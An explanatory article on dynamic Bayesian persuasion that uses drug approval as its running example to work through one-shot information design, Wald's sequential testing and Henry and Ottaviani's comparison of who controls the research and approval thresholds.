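# Dynamic persuasion in research and approval: how a sender's control of evidence over time shapes a receiver's decision to approve

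## What is the problem, and what does the one-shot theory of persuasion say?

Dynamic persuasion, a topic in economic theory, concerns a sender who wants a receiver's approval and controls the evidence on which the receiver will decide. The evidence comes in over time, so the sender has to keep choosing whether to produce more, and the receiver has to judge when there is enough. The usual example is a drug company and a drug regulator. The company designs and pays for the clinical trials, and it profits if the drug reaches the market. The regulator sees the results and approves or rejects the drug. A prosecutor and a judge have a similar relationship, as do a developer with a new technology and a firm that might buy it.

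In economists' terms, the sender wants approval and the receiver decides whether to grant it. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, model drug approval in a form that most later work shares. The drug is either good or bad, and at first neither side knows which. Rejection gives both sides zero. Approval gives the sender the same benefit either way, while the receiver gains if the drug is good and loses if it is bad. The decision is irreversible. The sender's indifference to quality is a simplification, since a company that sells a harmful drug may face lawsuits and a damaged reputation. Henry and Ottaviani note that the model can include such losses, though the analysis must then treat more cases separately.

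The receiver can be persuaded even though it knows that the sender wants approval and chose its trials with that in mind. We can see why in the simplest case, where the sender runs a single trial that costs nothing and takes no time.

### Beliefs and the myopic cutoff

Suppose that both sides start out giving the drug a 30% chance of being good. This starting probability is the prior belief, $q_0 = 0.3$. Suppose also that the receiver gets +1 from approving a good drug and −1 from approving a bad one. If it had to decide at once, holding some belief $q$ that the drug is good, approval would be worth $q \cdot 1 + (1-q)\cdot(-1)$ to it, and rejection zero. The two are equal at

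$$\hat q = 0.5.$$

This is the myopic cutoff, the belief at which a receiver who must decide immediately is indifferent between approving and rejecting. It is called myopic because it ignores what the receiver might learn by waiting. With a prior of 0.3, the receiver rejects unless new evidence changes its mind.

A trial changes its mind through Bayes' rule. Let a good drug pass the trial with probability $a$ and a bad drug with probability $b$. After a pass, the receiver's new belief, the posterior, is

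$$\Pr(\text{good} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.3\,a}{0.3\,a + 0.7\,b}.$$

Suppose 30 of 100 drugs are good, and a test passes all 30 good ones and 10 of the 70 bad ones. Then 30 of the 40 drugs that pass are good, so the belief that a drug is good is 0.75 after a pass and zero after a failure. A drug passes 40% of the time, so the average belief is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.3, which equals the prior.

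That last equality holds for every trial. A trial sorts the 100 drugs into groups, but 30 of them are good however they are sorted, so the posteriors, each weighted by how often it occurs, must average to the prior. No sender can therefore design a trial that raises the receiver's belief on average. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, the paper that founded the modern theory, call this condition Bayes plausibility. They also prove the converse, that any set of posteriors that averages to the prior can be produced by some trial. The sender can therefore choose among the ways of spreading the receiver's belief around 0.3 instead of searching through all possible trials.

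### The sender's best trial

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's own example, a prosecutor wants a conviction and a judge wants to convict only the guilty. The prior probability of guilt is 0.3, and the judge convicts if the probability after seeing the evidence is at least 0.5. The drug example uses the same numbers. The table shows what happens to 100 drugs under five trials the sender might choose.

| Trial | Good drugs that pass (of 30) | Bad drugs that pass (of 70) | Belief after a pass | Drugs approved | Receiver's total payoff |
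|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| Fully revealing | 30 | 0 | 1 | 30 | +30 |
| Somewhat lenient | 30 | 10 | 0.75 | 40 | +20 |
| Sender's best | 30 | 30 | 0.5 | 60 | 0 |
| Too lenient | 30 | 40 | 0.43 | 0 | 0 |

An honest and perfectly accurate trial gets the company 30 approvals. The company can get more by designing a trial that some bad drugs also pass, because the receiver doesn't need to be certain that a drug is good, only to believe it with probability 0.5. Each bad drug that passes adds an approval but lowers the receiver's belief that a passing drug is good. The company lets bad drugs pass until that belief falls to exactly 0.5. If any more passed, the receiver would approve nothing.

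Under the trial that is best for the company, a failure must also prove that the drug is bad. If some good drugs failed, the company could redesign the trial so that they passed. That would add approvals and raise the average quality of the drugs that pass, so the company could let more bad drugs pass and still win approval. The receiver's belief that the drug is good therefore ends up at zero after a failure and at the approval cutoff after a pass.

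The arithmetic follows from Bayes plausibility. If the belief is 0.5 with probability $x$ and zero otherwise, then $0.5x = 0.3$ and $x = 0.6$. The receiver approves with probability 0.6. Every good drug passes, and so do 30 of the 70 bad ones, a share of 3/7 or about 43%. For any prior below the cutoff,

$$\Pr(\text{approval}) = \frac{q_0}{\hat q}, \qquad \Pr(\text{pass} \mid \text{bad}) = \frac{q_0}{1-q_0}\cdot\frac{1-\hat q}{\hat q}.$$

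The receiver knows that 70% of drugs are bad and still approves 60% of all drugs. It isn't deceived. It knows how the trial is designed and that half of the drugs it approves are bad, but at a belief of 0.5 it has no better option than to approve. The sender takes the whole value of the evidence. For every 100 drugs, the receiver's 30 good approvals and 30 bad ones cancel, so its payoff is zero, the same as if it had rejected every drug without looking at a trial. A fully revealing trial would have given it a payoff of 30.

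A more cautious receiver does no better. If the loss from a bad drug is 3 instead of 1, the cutoff rises to 0.75, and the company's best trial is now the "somewhat lenient" one in the table, with 40 approvals of which 10 are bad. Fewer bad drugs reach patients, but the receiver's payoff is 30 − 3 × 10, which is again zero. The one-shot solution has no false negatives (good drugs that are rejected) and as many false positives (bad drugs that are approved) as the receiver will accept. Henry and Ottaviani, who judge outcomes by the sum of both sides' payoffs, consider those false positives socially excessive.

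### Concavification

The argument so far relied on there being only two states and two decisions. Kamenica and Gentzkow's general method uses a graph with the receiver's belief on the horizontal axis and the sender's resulting payoff on the vertical axis, counting approval as 1. In the drug example, the graph is a step, with a payoff of 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 for beliefs of 0.5 or higher.

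A trial with two possible results gives two points on this graph. The two beliefs average to the prior, so the sender's expected payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining the points. With a prior of 0.3, the fully revealing trial gives the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which has height 0.3 at the prior. The line from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1) has height 0.6 there, and no other line between two points of the graph is higher at that prior.

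Doing this for every prior gives a new curve, equal to $2q$ up to the cutoff and 1 beyond it. This is the smallest concave function that is never below the sender's payoff. The game theorists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler used the same construction for repeated games in which one player knows more than the other, and called it the concavification of the original function. Its height at the prior is the most the sender can get from any trial, and the gap between the two curves is the sender's gain from persuasion. There is no gap above 0.5, where the receiver would approve the drug anyway. A company in that position should run no trial, because evidence could only hurt it.

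The sender does best to reveal nothing where the payoff curve is concave and everything where it is convex. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example of a lobbyist who funds studies to sway a politician, the politician picks a policy from a continuous scale instead of approving or rejecting. The lobbyist then commissions either a fully revealing study or none, except in a knife-edge case where all studies do equally well. The trial in the drug example is only half-informative because the yes-or-no decision puts a jump in the payoff curve, which gives the sender a reason to bring the receiver's belief exactly to the point where the jump occurs.

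At a belief of exactly 0.5 the receiver is indifferent, so it could reject. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that it approves. For drugs this assumption matters little, because a company that aims at 0.51 instead gets approval with probability 0.3/0.51, or about 0.588 rather than 0.6, from a receiver who strictly prefers to approve. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024), in *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion*, show that in models with finitely many states and actions, the assumption matters little as long as every action the receiver might choose is its only best choice at some belief. Their counterexample is a judge who regards life imprisonment and the death penalty as equivalent, facing a prosecutor who prefers acquittal to execution. No evidence can make the judge strictly prefer prison to execution, and if the judge breaks the tie in favor of execution, the prosecutor does best by revealing nothing.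 Simple yes-or-no approval decisions do not have this problem.

### Which assumptions a research process breaks

The one-shot solution assumes that evidence is free and instant. Gathering evidence over time complicates this solution more than expense alone does. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2013) showed that concavification still finds the best signal when its cost is proportional to the expected reduction in uncertainty. But a company that watches results accumulate over several years can stop when they look bad, and if each further month costs money, it will sometimes give up on a good drug. These false negatives don't occur in the one-shot solution, where a failure proves that the drug is bad.

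The theory also assumes that the sender can commit to any experiment, including one that passes bad drugs at a rate of exactly 3/7. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend the wide choice of experiments by reinterpreting the state as the result of the most informative test available. The sender then chooses only how much noise to add to that result or how coarsely to report it. To defend the assumption of commitment, they cite medicine, where the major journals consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling patients, and companies must submit trial designs in advance to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator.

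Their second defence is that the sender has no wish to go on investigating after the best trial. If the receiver's belief is zero, no further evidence will help, and if it is 0.5, the sender already has its approval. This holds only if the trial leaves the receiver at exactly one of those two beliefs. A real trial can easily leave the receiver at 0.4, and the sender would then very much like to run another. A promise not to do so would therefore be valuable, but it is not obvious who could enforce it. Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2021) make the general point in *Keeping the Listener Engaged* that when evidence takes time to produce, the sender can commit to the experiment it is running now but not to later ones.

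Finally, the receiver in the one-shot theory sits through the whole trial before deciding. This is harmless if the receiver has no listening cost (the time or attention it spends while evidence comes in). But the one-shot solution leaves the receiver with no gain from the trial, so a receiver with even a small listening cost would do better to decide at once.

The theory also assumes that the receiver is a Bayesian who updates a prior belief, whereas drug regulators often apply a fixed statistical test. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) discusses persuasion theory alongside an older tradition in trial design that starts from such a test. In that tradition, the experimenter has prior beliefs about the drug and chooses the sample size by averaging the test's power, its chance of detecting a real effect, over those beliefs. A company in that position aims to meet the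 test's threshold, and the receiver's belief does not enter its calculation.

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication between the same two parties gives the sender a larger gain. The 0.6 in the running example is therefore an upper bound on what the sender can achieve with less commitment power. Kamenica and Gentzkow do not claim that all their conditions hold in practice, but the bound is useful even where nobody could reach it.

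### Three kinds of informed sender

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's basic model, the sender knows no more than the receiver at any point. Papers that relax this assumption often describe the sender as "informed" or "privately informed", but the meaning of these terms varies between papers.

A sender may know something before the research starts. The Paris School of Economics' *Informed persuasion* (2021) gives the example of a drug company that has privately collected data on a drug's efficacy before it registers a trial. The choice of trial is then a clue to what the company knows, because a company with good data has less to fear from a demanding test, and a receiver may read a lenient one as a bad sign. In *Informed Information Design*, Koessler and Skreta (2022) rework the judge example with a prosecutor who knows whether the defendant is guilty. If the judge can only acquit or impose a single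 sentence, the one-shot solution still holds, because a prosecutor with a guilty defendant already gets a conviction every time. The solution becomes fragile when they add a longer sentence that the judge imposes only when more certain of guilt. A prosecutor who knows the defendant is guilty would then rather reveal everything, for a payoff of 3, than keep to the old solution, for a payoff of 2. The old solution is still an equilibrium in the standard sense, but only if the judge reacts to such a disclosure plan with beliefs that Koessler and Skreta find implausible.

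A different sender starts out ignorant, learns privately from each result, and decides what to pass on. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) helps identify what this sender lacks by splitting commitment into three parts: the receiver sees which experiments the sender runs, the sender discloses everything it finds, and the sender cannot fabricate results. Only the last restriction applies to the sender in that paper. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies an intermediate case, in which the first trial is public and any later ones are private. The outcome depends on whether the sender could still gain by selectively reporting another result after the public trial. In the 0.3 example it could not, for the reason Kamenica and Gentzkow gave. The public trial leaves the receiver's belief at either zero or 0.5, and the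 sender has nothing left to gain at either, so it can still obtain approval with probability 0.6.

The remaining sender has no private information at any stage and controls only how much research takes place in public. Brocas and Carrillo (2005), in *A Theory of Influence*, were the first to study this case on its own. One of their examples is a committee chair who hears exactly what the other members hear but decides when to end the discussion and call a vote. A university press text on their work, *Too much information?* (2008), gives the example of a pharmaceutical company that must publish every study but can still decline to run follow-up trials once the early ones show no problems.

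Brocas and Carrillo stress that declining to look for evidence is different from hiding it. A receiver who knows that the sender is withholding a result will suspect that it is unfavorable. But the receiver learns nothing from the sender's decision to stop looking, because the sender based it on facts they both had. The sender still benefits from being able to stop, even without keeping secrets.

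If the company cannot falsify its results and the receiver assumes any missing result is unfavorable, the company ends up disclosing its private results, and the outcome is the same as if all the research had been public. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, this also requires that the receiver can observe how long the research went on. Dai and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, since in their model the freedom to hide results can hurt the sender only when the receiver is unsure how many extra experiments the sender could have run.

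## What changes when evidence has to be gathered step by step?

In the one-shot theory, the company designs a trial and waits for a single result. Real trials produce results patient by patient, and after each result the company can enrol more people, apply for approval or give up. Statisticians studied such decisions long before economists connected them with persuasion, but they assumed that the same person paid for the evidence and acted on it.

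### Wald's sequential test

The economists Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis encountered the problem during the Second World War, as analysts at the US government's Statistical Research Group at Columbia University. Coleman recounts in *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* that the problem led the statistician Abraham Wald to formulate sequential analysis. A conventional test fixes the number of observations in advance, whereas the tests in Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) let the tester decide after each observation whether to take another.

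One more observation costs money, but it may prevent a mistake. Its value is highest when the tester is unsure what to do and lowest when the evidence already points strongly one way, because a single result is then unlikely to change the decision. The best policy therefore has two thresholds. The tester rejects when the belief that the drug is good falls to the lower one, approves when it rises to the upper one, and keeps sampling in between. With a constant cost per observation and no deadline, the thresholds stay constant. A tester whose belief is 0.6 faces the same choice after 1,000 patients as after 100, because the money already spent cannot be recovered. Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, studied the general problem of choosing among several actions when sampling is costly and wrong actions cause losses.

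Henry and Ottaviani divide the role of Wald's decision maker between a sender, who runs and pays for the research, and a receiver, who makes the final decision. To understand the effect of this division, we need to describe how beliefs change as evidence comes in.

### How beliefs move

Odds are easier to follow here than probabilities. A belief of 0.3 means odds of 3 to 7 that the drug is good. Suppose each patient's result is favorable with probability 0.6 if the drug is good and 0.4 if it is bad. By Bayes' rule, a favorable result multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and an unfavorable one divides them by 1.5. Each result therefore moves the logarithm of the odds up or down by about 0.41. The belief depends only on how many more favorable results than unfavorable ones there have been, regardless of their order or total number.

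The continuous-time model makes the results very small and very frequent. Let $X_t$ be the running total of the evidence at time $t$:

$$dX_t = \pm\mu\,dt + \sigma\,dB_t.$$

The total drifts upward at rate $\mu$ if the drug is good and downward at the same rate if it is bad. $B_t$ is Brownian motion, the continuous counterpart of a random walk, and $\sigma$ measures how much this noise moves the total. The noise outweighs the drift over short periods, so the total can easily rise for a month even if the drug is bad, but the drift dominates over long periods. The signal-to-noise ratio is the gap between the two drifts divided by $\sigma$, $\kappa = 2\mu/\sigma$.

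If $p_t$ is the belief at time $t$, the log-odds are

$$\ln\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \frac{2\mu}{\sigma^2}X_t.$$

Per unit of time, the log-odds that the drug is good rise on average by $\kappa^2/2$ if it is good and fall by $\kappa^2/2$ if it is bad, with a variance of $\kappa^2$ in both cases. The sender and receiver don't know which case they are in, so they expect no change in $p_t$, their belief that the drug is good. Urgun and Whitmeyer (2026), in *Best Garbling is No Garbling*, write its movement as $dp_t = \kappa\,p_t(1-p_t)\,dW_t$, where $W_t$ is again Brownian motion. The belief moves fastest at 0.5 and hardly at all near 0 or 1, even after a surprising result.

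Wald's thresholds then depend on the cost of research per unit of time, $c$, only through the ratio $2c/\kappa^2$, so expensive research can still be worth doing if it is informative enough. Take a single decision maker who gains 1 from approving a good drug, loses 1 from approving a bad one and pays for the research. If $2c/\kappa^2$ is 0.1, this decision maker keeps sampling while the probability they assign to the drug being good is between about 0.13 and 0.87. If the ratio is 0.28, the range shrinks to 0.30 to 0.70.

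### Influence from stopping alone

When Wald's decision maker is split into a sender who controls research and a receiver who acts on it, the two can have different goals even if evidence is free. *Influence through ignorance* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2007), the published version of *Theory of Influence*, models a sender who controls only when public research stops. The sender can produce any number of signals, free and without delay, and each signal indicates the true state with probability $\theta$ greater than one half. Once the sender stops, the receiver acts.

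Suppose the sender starts at belief $p$ and stops at either a lower belief $p_L$ or a higher one $p_H$. The final belief must average to the starting one, which determines how often each end comes first:

$$\Pr(\text{reach } p_H \text{ first}) = \frac{p-p_L}{p_H-p_L}.$$

This probability is higher for a good drug, at $p_H/p$ times its overall value, and lower for a bad one, at $(1-p_H)/(1-p)$ times that value.

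These formulas don't depend on the accuracy of the signals, $\theta$. More accurate signals end the research sooner, but Brocas and Carrillo show that they don't change the chance of ending at one belief rather than the other. Accurate signals are right more often, but a wrong one shifts the belief further in the wrong direction.

This holds exactly only if the sender can stop at precisely the belief it wants, so Brocas and Carrillo treat the number of signals as if it could take fractional values. When results come in whole numbers, the sender does worse. In the drug example, with results that are right 60% of the time, two more favorable results than unfavorable ones raise the belief from 0.3 to 0.49, just short of the cutoff. A lead of three raises it to 0.59. The company needs that lead of three, so its chance of approval is 0.3/0.59, or about 0.51, instead of 0.6. With results that are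 right only 51% of the time, each result moves the belief so little that the chance is 0.59, so a company with free evidence would rather have many weak results than a few strong ones.

In Brocas and Carrillo's model, the receiver has three options, so the sender may also have to decide whether to settle for the middle one. For example, a committee might hire a candidate if it thinks the candidate is good with probability at least 2/3, reject below 1/3 and otherwise postpone. The chair wants the candidate hired regardless of quality and prefers postponement to rejection. Starting from a belief of 1/2, the chair keeps the discussion going and calls a vote as soon as the belief reaches 2/3. If it drops to 1/3 first, the chair can settle for postponement or continue. From 1/3, the belief is as likely to reach 2/3 as to fall to zero, so the chair continues if postponement is worth less than half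 as much as hiring. A chair who continues at 1/3 has a 3/4 chance overall of getting the candidate hired, and a 1/2 chance if the candidate is bad.

The chair has less influence if the committee can investigate for itself. Suppose postponement is worth 1 to the committee, a correct decision to hire or reject is worth 1.5, and the committee can learn the truth by giving up 0.3 of its payoff. If the chair called a vote at a belief of 2/3, the committee would investigate before deciding. To prevent this, the chair has to continue until the belief reaches 0.8, which lowers the chance of hiring from 0.75 to 0.625. The committee never investigates, but it benefits from being able to. As the payoff lost by investigating approaches zero, so does the chair's advantage. A University of Southern California press release reports a similar effect among media outlets, where competition leads them to release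 more information and weakens each one's influence.

### Informer authority

Henry and Ottaviani add to this model a cost of research $c$ per unit of time and a discount rate $r$ for both sides. At each moment the sender does more research, applies for approval or gives up. Everyone sees the research results. If the sender applies, the receiver must approve or reject, and either decision ends the game. They call this regime informer authority and compare it with two others in which the receiver has more power. Their historical example is American drug regulation after 1905, when the American Medical Association set up its Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry. The council could refuse to endorse a drug on the evidence its maker presented, but it could not ask for more research.

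We can solve the game backward from the application. The receiver has no option to wait, so it approves if the belief is at or above its myopic cutoff, $\hat q$, and rejects otherwise. Once the belief reaches $\hat q$, the sender can apply and collect its full benefit, $v$. Further research would cost money, delay the benefit, and might turn up bad news that prevents approval. The sender therefore stops research and applies as soon as the belief reaches $\hat q$, which is 0.5 in the drug example.

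The receiver is indifferent at $\hat q$, so it would lose nothing by asking for more evidence if the rules allowed it. Che and colleagues point out that the rules must also stop the receiver from deciding early to save its listening cost.

The harder decision for the sender is when to give up. Let $s$ be its abandonment threshold and $S$ the approval threshold it faces. Its expected payoff at belief $q$ is

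$$u(q) = v\,A(q) - \frac{c}{r}\bigl[1 - A(q) - R(q)\bigr].$$

$A(q)$ is the present value of one dollar that the sender receives when the belief reaches $S$, if it does so before reaching $s$. $R(q)$ is the present value of one dollar received when the belief reaches $s$ first. Research that went on forever would cost $c/r$, and the bracket subtracts the part of that cost the sender avoids by stopping.

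Lowering the abandonment threshold $s$ gives an unpromising drug more time to produce favorable evidence, which raises the chance of approval. But the sender also pays for more research on drugs that will mostly fail. The best threshold is where the gain from a slightly lower $s$ equals the added research cost. Henry and Ottaviani observe in their 2014 draft that delay itself gives the sender no reason to abandon a drug, because rejection is worth zero whether it comes today or in ten years. The only reason is the cost of research, so a sender with free research would never abandon a drug, however impatient it was.

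### How long research takes

To put numbers on this trade-off we need to know how long research lasts on average. Without discounting there is a short formula for it. If research starts at belief $p_0$ and stops at a random time $T$ with belief $p_T$, then

$$E[T] = \frac{2}{\kappa^2}\bigl(E[\Psi(p_T)] - \Psi(p_0)\bigr), \qquad \Psi(p) = (2p-1)\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The reason is that the log-odds drift toward the truth at a rate of $\kappa^2/2$, upward for a good drug and downward for a bad one. On average, they therefore move toward the truth by $\kappa^2/2$ times the average duration of the research. At a belief $p$, the log-odds in favor of the truth are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ if the drug is good, which has probability $p$, and $-\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ if it is bad, which has probability $1-p$. $\Psi(p)$ is the probability-weighted average of these two values. Its expected increase between the start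 and end of research equals the average distance moved, so dividing that increase by $\kappa^2/2$ gives the expected time.

Morris and Strack (2019) derived this result in terms of costs in *The Wald Problem and the Relation of Sequential Sampling and Ex-Ante Information Costs*. If each unit of time costs $c$, the expected cost is $c\,E[T]$, which depends only on the probability of each final belief. Two research plans that lead to the same final beliefs with the same probabilities therefore cost the same on average, even if one has a far more complicated stopping rule.

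$\Psi$ equals zero at a belief of 0.5 and grows without limit toward 0 and 1. Certainty would therefore take forever and, at any positive cost per month, be infinitely expensive. The entropy cost common in economics is instead proportional to the expected reduction in uncertainty, so certainty has a finite cost. Morris and Strack show that entropy cost corresponds to research whose cost per unit of time falls as the belief approaches 0 or 1. It would be odd for a trial's monthly cost to fall because the answer was becoming clear, and they consider this pattern less natural for physical evidence, though plausible for mental effort.

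### The drug example with a research bill

The company in the earlier example has a prior of 0.3, and the receiver approves at 0.5. We assume that the company's benefit from approval is 1, that there is no discounting, and that $2c/\kappa^2 = 0.281$. If we scale time so that $\kappa = 1$ per year, research costs about 14% of the value of approval each year. The table shows what the company can expect from different abandonment thresholds.

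| Company gives up at | Probability of approval | Expected research bill | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.27 |

The best choice is 0.10. Continuing research down to 0.01 would win approval for a few more drugs but nearly triple the cost of research.

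The formulas above give a probability of (0.3 − 0.1)/(0.5 − 0.1) = 0.5 that the belief reaches 0.5 before 0.1. The chance is 0.5 × 0.5/0.3, or 83%, for a good drug and 0.5 × 0.5/0.7, or 36%, for a bad one. Out of 100 drugs, the company abandons 50, including 5 good ones, and the receiver approves the other 50, 25 good and 25 bad. About 17% of good drugs are therefore abandoned, compared with none in the one-shot solution, where the company obtained 60 approvals.

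The average research time, $E[T]$, is calculated from $\Psi$, which is 0 at 0.5, 1.758 at 0.1 and 0.339 at 0.3. Half of all projects end at 0.5 and half at 0.1, so $E[T]$ is 2 × (0.5 × 1.758 − 0.339), or about 1.08 years. At 14% a year, the research costs 0.15 in total.

The company's expected payoff falls from 0.6 in the one-shot solution to 0.35. Lost approvals account for 0.10 of the drop, and the cost of research accounts for the other 0.15. The receiver still gains nothing from the evidence, because its 25 good approvals and 25 bad ones cancel. It makes fewer bad approvals than in the one-shot solution but misses more good ones.

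By comparison, the single decision maker who faced the same cost ratio sampled between 0.30 and 0.70. The company continues below 0.30, where that decision maker would have given up, because it loses nothing if a bad drug is approved. It stops at 0.5, where the decision maker would have been most eager to learn more.

### Why a stricter receiver loses more good drugs

The abandonment threshold also depends on how much evidence the receiver requires. Without discounting, the best $s$ for a given $S$ satisfies

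$$\frac{v\,\kappa^2}{2c} = \Psi(S) - \Psi(s) - \Psi'(s)(S-s).$$

The right-hand side measures how far the curve $\Psi$ at $S$ lies above its tangent at $s$. Because the curve is convex, the gap widens when $S$ rises and narrows when $s$ rises. The left-hand side depends only on the cost and benefit of research, so if the receiver raises $S$, the sender must raise $s$ to keep the two sides equal. Henry and Ottaviani prove that this result also holds with discounting.

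A drug at a belief of 0.12 is worth testing further if the belief only has to reach 0.5 for approval. If it has to reach 0.75, the drug needs more favorable evidence and is less likely to be approved, so the company does better to stop. Requiring more evidence about promising drugs therefore leads companies to gather less evidence about unpromising ones. Henry and Ottaviani cite laboratory evidence of this response from Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey (2012).

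The effect can be large. The more cautious receiver loses 3 from a bad drug and approves only at 0.75. With free evidence, it approved 40 of 100 drugs, including all 30 good ones. With the research costs above, the company raises its abandonment threshold from 0.10 to about 0.19, and approvals fall to about 20, of which 15 are good and 5 bad. Half of the good drugs now go unapproved, and the receiver's payoff is still zero, since 15 − 3 × 5 = 0.

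### Back to the one-shot solution

As research gets cheaper, the company gives up later. For an approval threshold of 0.5 and a benefit of 1, the condition above simplifies to

$$s = \frac12\left(1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 4c/\kappa^2}}\right),$$

which goes to zero with the cost. The next table follows the drug example from expensive to free research.

| Cost ratio $2c/\kappa^2$ | Company gives up at | Probability of approval | Good drugs lost | Bad drugs approved | Company's payoff |
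|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.889 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 44% | 24% | 0.14 |
| 0.281 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 17% | 36% | 0.35 |
| 0.117 | 0.05 | 0.56 | 7% | 40% | 0.46 |
| 0.021 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 1% | 42% | 0.56 |
| 0 | never | 0.60 | 0% | 43% | 0.60 |

The last row is the one-shot solution. At the other extreme, when the cost ratio exceeds about 2.6, the company doesn't start research because its abandonment threshold rises above the prior of 0.3.

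Discounting lowers the company's payoff in a different way. With free research the company never gives up, but it has to wait for its approvals. Henry and Ottaviani's expressions then reduce to

$$u(q_0) = v\,\frac{q_0}{\hat q}\left(\frac{q_0/(1-q_0)}{\hat q/(1-\hat q)}\right)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \tfrac12\left(\sqrt{1+8r/\kappa^2}-1\right).$$

With $\kappa = 1$ and a discount rate of 5% a year, the payoff is 0.56. As $r$ goes to zero, the exponent also goes to zero and the payoff approaches $v\,q_0/\hat q$, or 0.6. Henry and Ottaviani prove more generally that the sender's payoff under informer authority converges to the one-shot value as the research cost and the discount rate both go to zero.

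Convergence is a little surprising because the company in this model can't design its experiment. It runs an ordinary trial and publishes everything. Bad drugs still pass at the one-shot rate of 3/7 because some have a lucky run, and the company stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough for approval. The rate follows from how the odds that the drug is good change during the trial. For a bad drug, these odds stay the same on average as evidence comes in. They start at 3/7 and, with free research, end at either 1, where the company applies, or 0. To average 3/7, they must reach 1 with probability 3/7.

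### What the sender no longer has to promise

Kamenica and Gentzkow had to assume that the sender could commit to its experiment. The sequential sender doesn't need commitment, because it never wants to depart from its plan. The best $s$ depends on the approval threshold, the benefit and the cost, but not on the prior or the current belief. So a company that planned at 0.3 to give up at 0.10 will still want to give up at 0.10 when bad results have lowered the belief to 0.2. Continuing is worth 0.11 to the company at 0.2 and nothing at 0.10, so it carries on at 0.2 and stops at 0.10. If the belief is 0.4, the company does more research, whereas the one-shot sender would have been tempted to break a promise.

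Morris and Strack generalize the argument. Any distribution of final beliefs that averages to the prior can result from some rule for stopping a Brownian trial, although complete certainty takes unlimited time. With two states, then, a sender who can only choose when to stop can produce the same final beliefs as one who designs experiments, and only the cost differs. Its problem is the one-shot problem with a particular cost, and concavification solves it. We subtract $(2c/\kappa^2)\,\Psi(q)$ from the sender's payoff at each belief and draw the highest straight line between two points of the resulting curve. In the drug example, with a cost ratio of 0.281, that line starts at 0.10 and ends at 0.5. Morris and Strack add that the sender has no reason to deviate from such a rule, because continuing is best everywhere inside the interval and stopping is best at both ends.

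The result depends on there being only two states. With more than two, a single stream of evidence can't produce every set of final beliefs. For example, a drug might be useless, mildly helpful or very helpful, and the trial data might look much the same in the last two cases. No stopping rule will then sharply separate those two cases without also changing the probability that the drug is useless. A sender who could design the experiment freely might separate them without changing that probability.

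Under informer authority, the sender also keeps one kind of commitment. It can apply only once, which Henry and Ottaviani note in effect commits it to stop research after applying. The receiver therefore treats an application at a belief of 0.5 as a final offer. If the sender could resume research after a rejection, the receiver would reject at 0.5 and wait for better evidence.

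## Who should control the decision: the sender or the receiver?

Under informer authority, the receiver in the drug example approves half of all drugs and gains nothing from them. It would do better if it could send the company back for more evidence. Henry and Ottaviani compare informer authority with two regimes that allow this. Under no commitment, the receiver can wait for more evidence before deciding, but it cannot commit in advance to an approval threshold. Under evaluator commitment, it announces a binding approval threshold before research begins. In all three regimes, the company pays for the research and can give up at any time, so the receiver can influence the abandonment threshold only through the approval threshold it sets.

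### When the receiver can keep asking

In the no-commitment game, the company can respond to a refusal by doing more research or giving up. Henry and Ottaviani show that the outcome is the same as if the company chose the abandonment threshold and the receiver chose the approval threshold simultaneously, each correctly anticipating the other's choice.

To find the receiver's choice, let $O$ be the odds at which it approves, so that a threshold of 0.75 means $O = 3$. For every good drug approved at those odds, there are $1/O$ bad ones. A good approval is worth +1 and a bad one −1, so the receiver's expected payoff is

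$$q_0\,G\left(1-\frac1O\right),$$

where $G$ is the chance that a good drug wins approval, discounted for the delay. A stricter threshold improves the mix of approved drugs but lowers $G$. If the receiver raises $O$ by a small percentage, the last factor grows by $1/(O-1)$ times that percentage and $G$ shrinks by some multiple $\varphi$ of it. At the best threshold the two effects cancel:

$$\frac{1}{O-1}=\varphi, \qquad\text{so}\qquad O = 1+\frac1\varphi.$$

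The threshold is always above the myopic cutoff, where $O = 1$. At the cutoff, an approval is worth nothing to the receiver, so it loses nothing by waiting and might learn something.

How far above depends on $\varphi$. The formulas in Henry and Ottaviani's appendix give

$$\varphi = \gamma + \frac{1+2\gamma}{e^{(1+2\gamma)D}-1}.$$

Here $D$ is the distance in log-odds between the two thresholds, and $\gamma$ is the measure of impatience from the discounted one-shot limit, with $\gamma = 0$ when there is no discounting. The first term is the loss from approving later. The second reflects the risk that the company abandons a good drug after a run of bad results on the way to the higher threshold.

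Without discounting, only the second term remains, $o/(O-o)$, where $o$ is the odds at which the company gives up. This is smaller than $1/(O-1)$ whenever $o$ is below 1. So as long as the company abandons drugs at beliefs below 0.5, a receiver that doesn't discount always wants more evidence, however much it already has, because it pays nothing for the research and only impatience would make it stop.

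With a discount rate of 5% a year and a company that never gives up, $\varphi$ is about 0.092 and the receiver approves at 0.92. If the company gives up sooner, the receiver accepts a lower approval threshold, because additional testing is more likely to end in abandonment. The company gives up sooner when the receiver raises that threshold. Because the receiver's response slopes down and the company's slopes up, they cross at a single pair of thresholds, where neither side wants to change.

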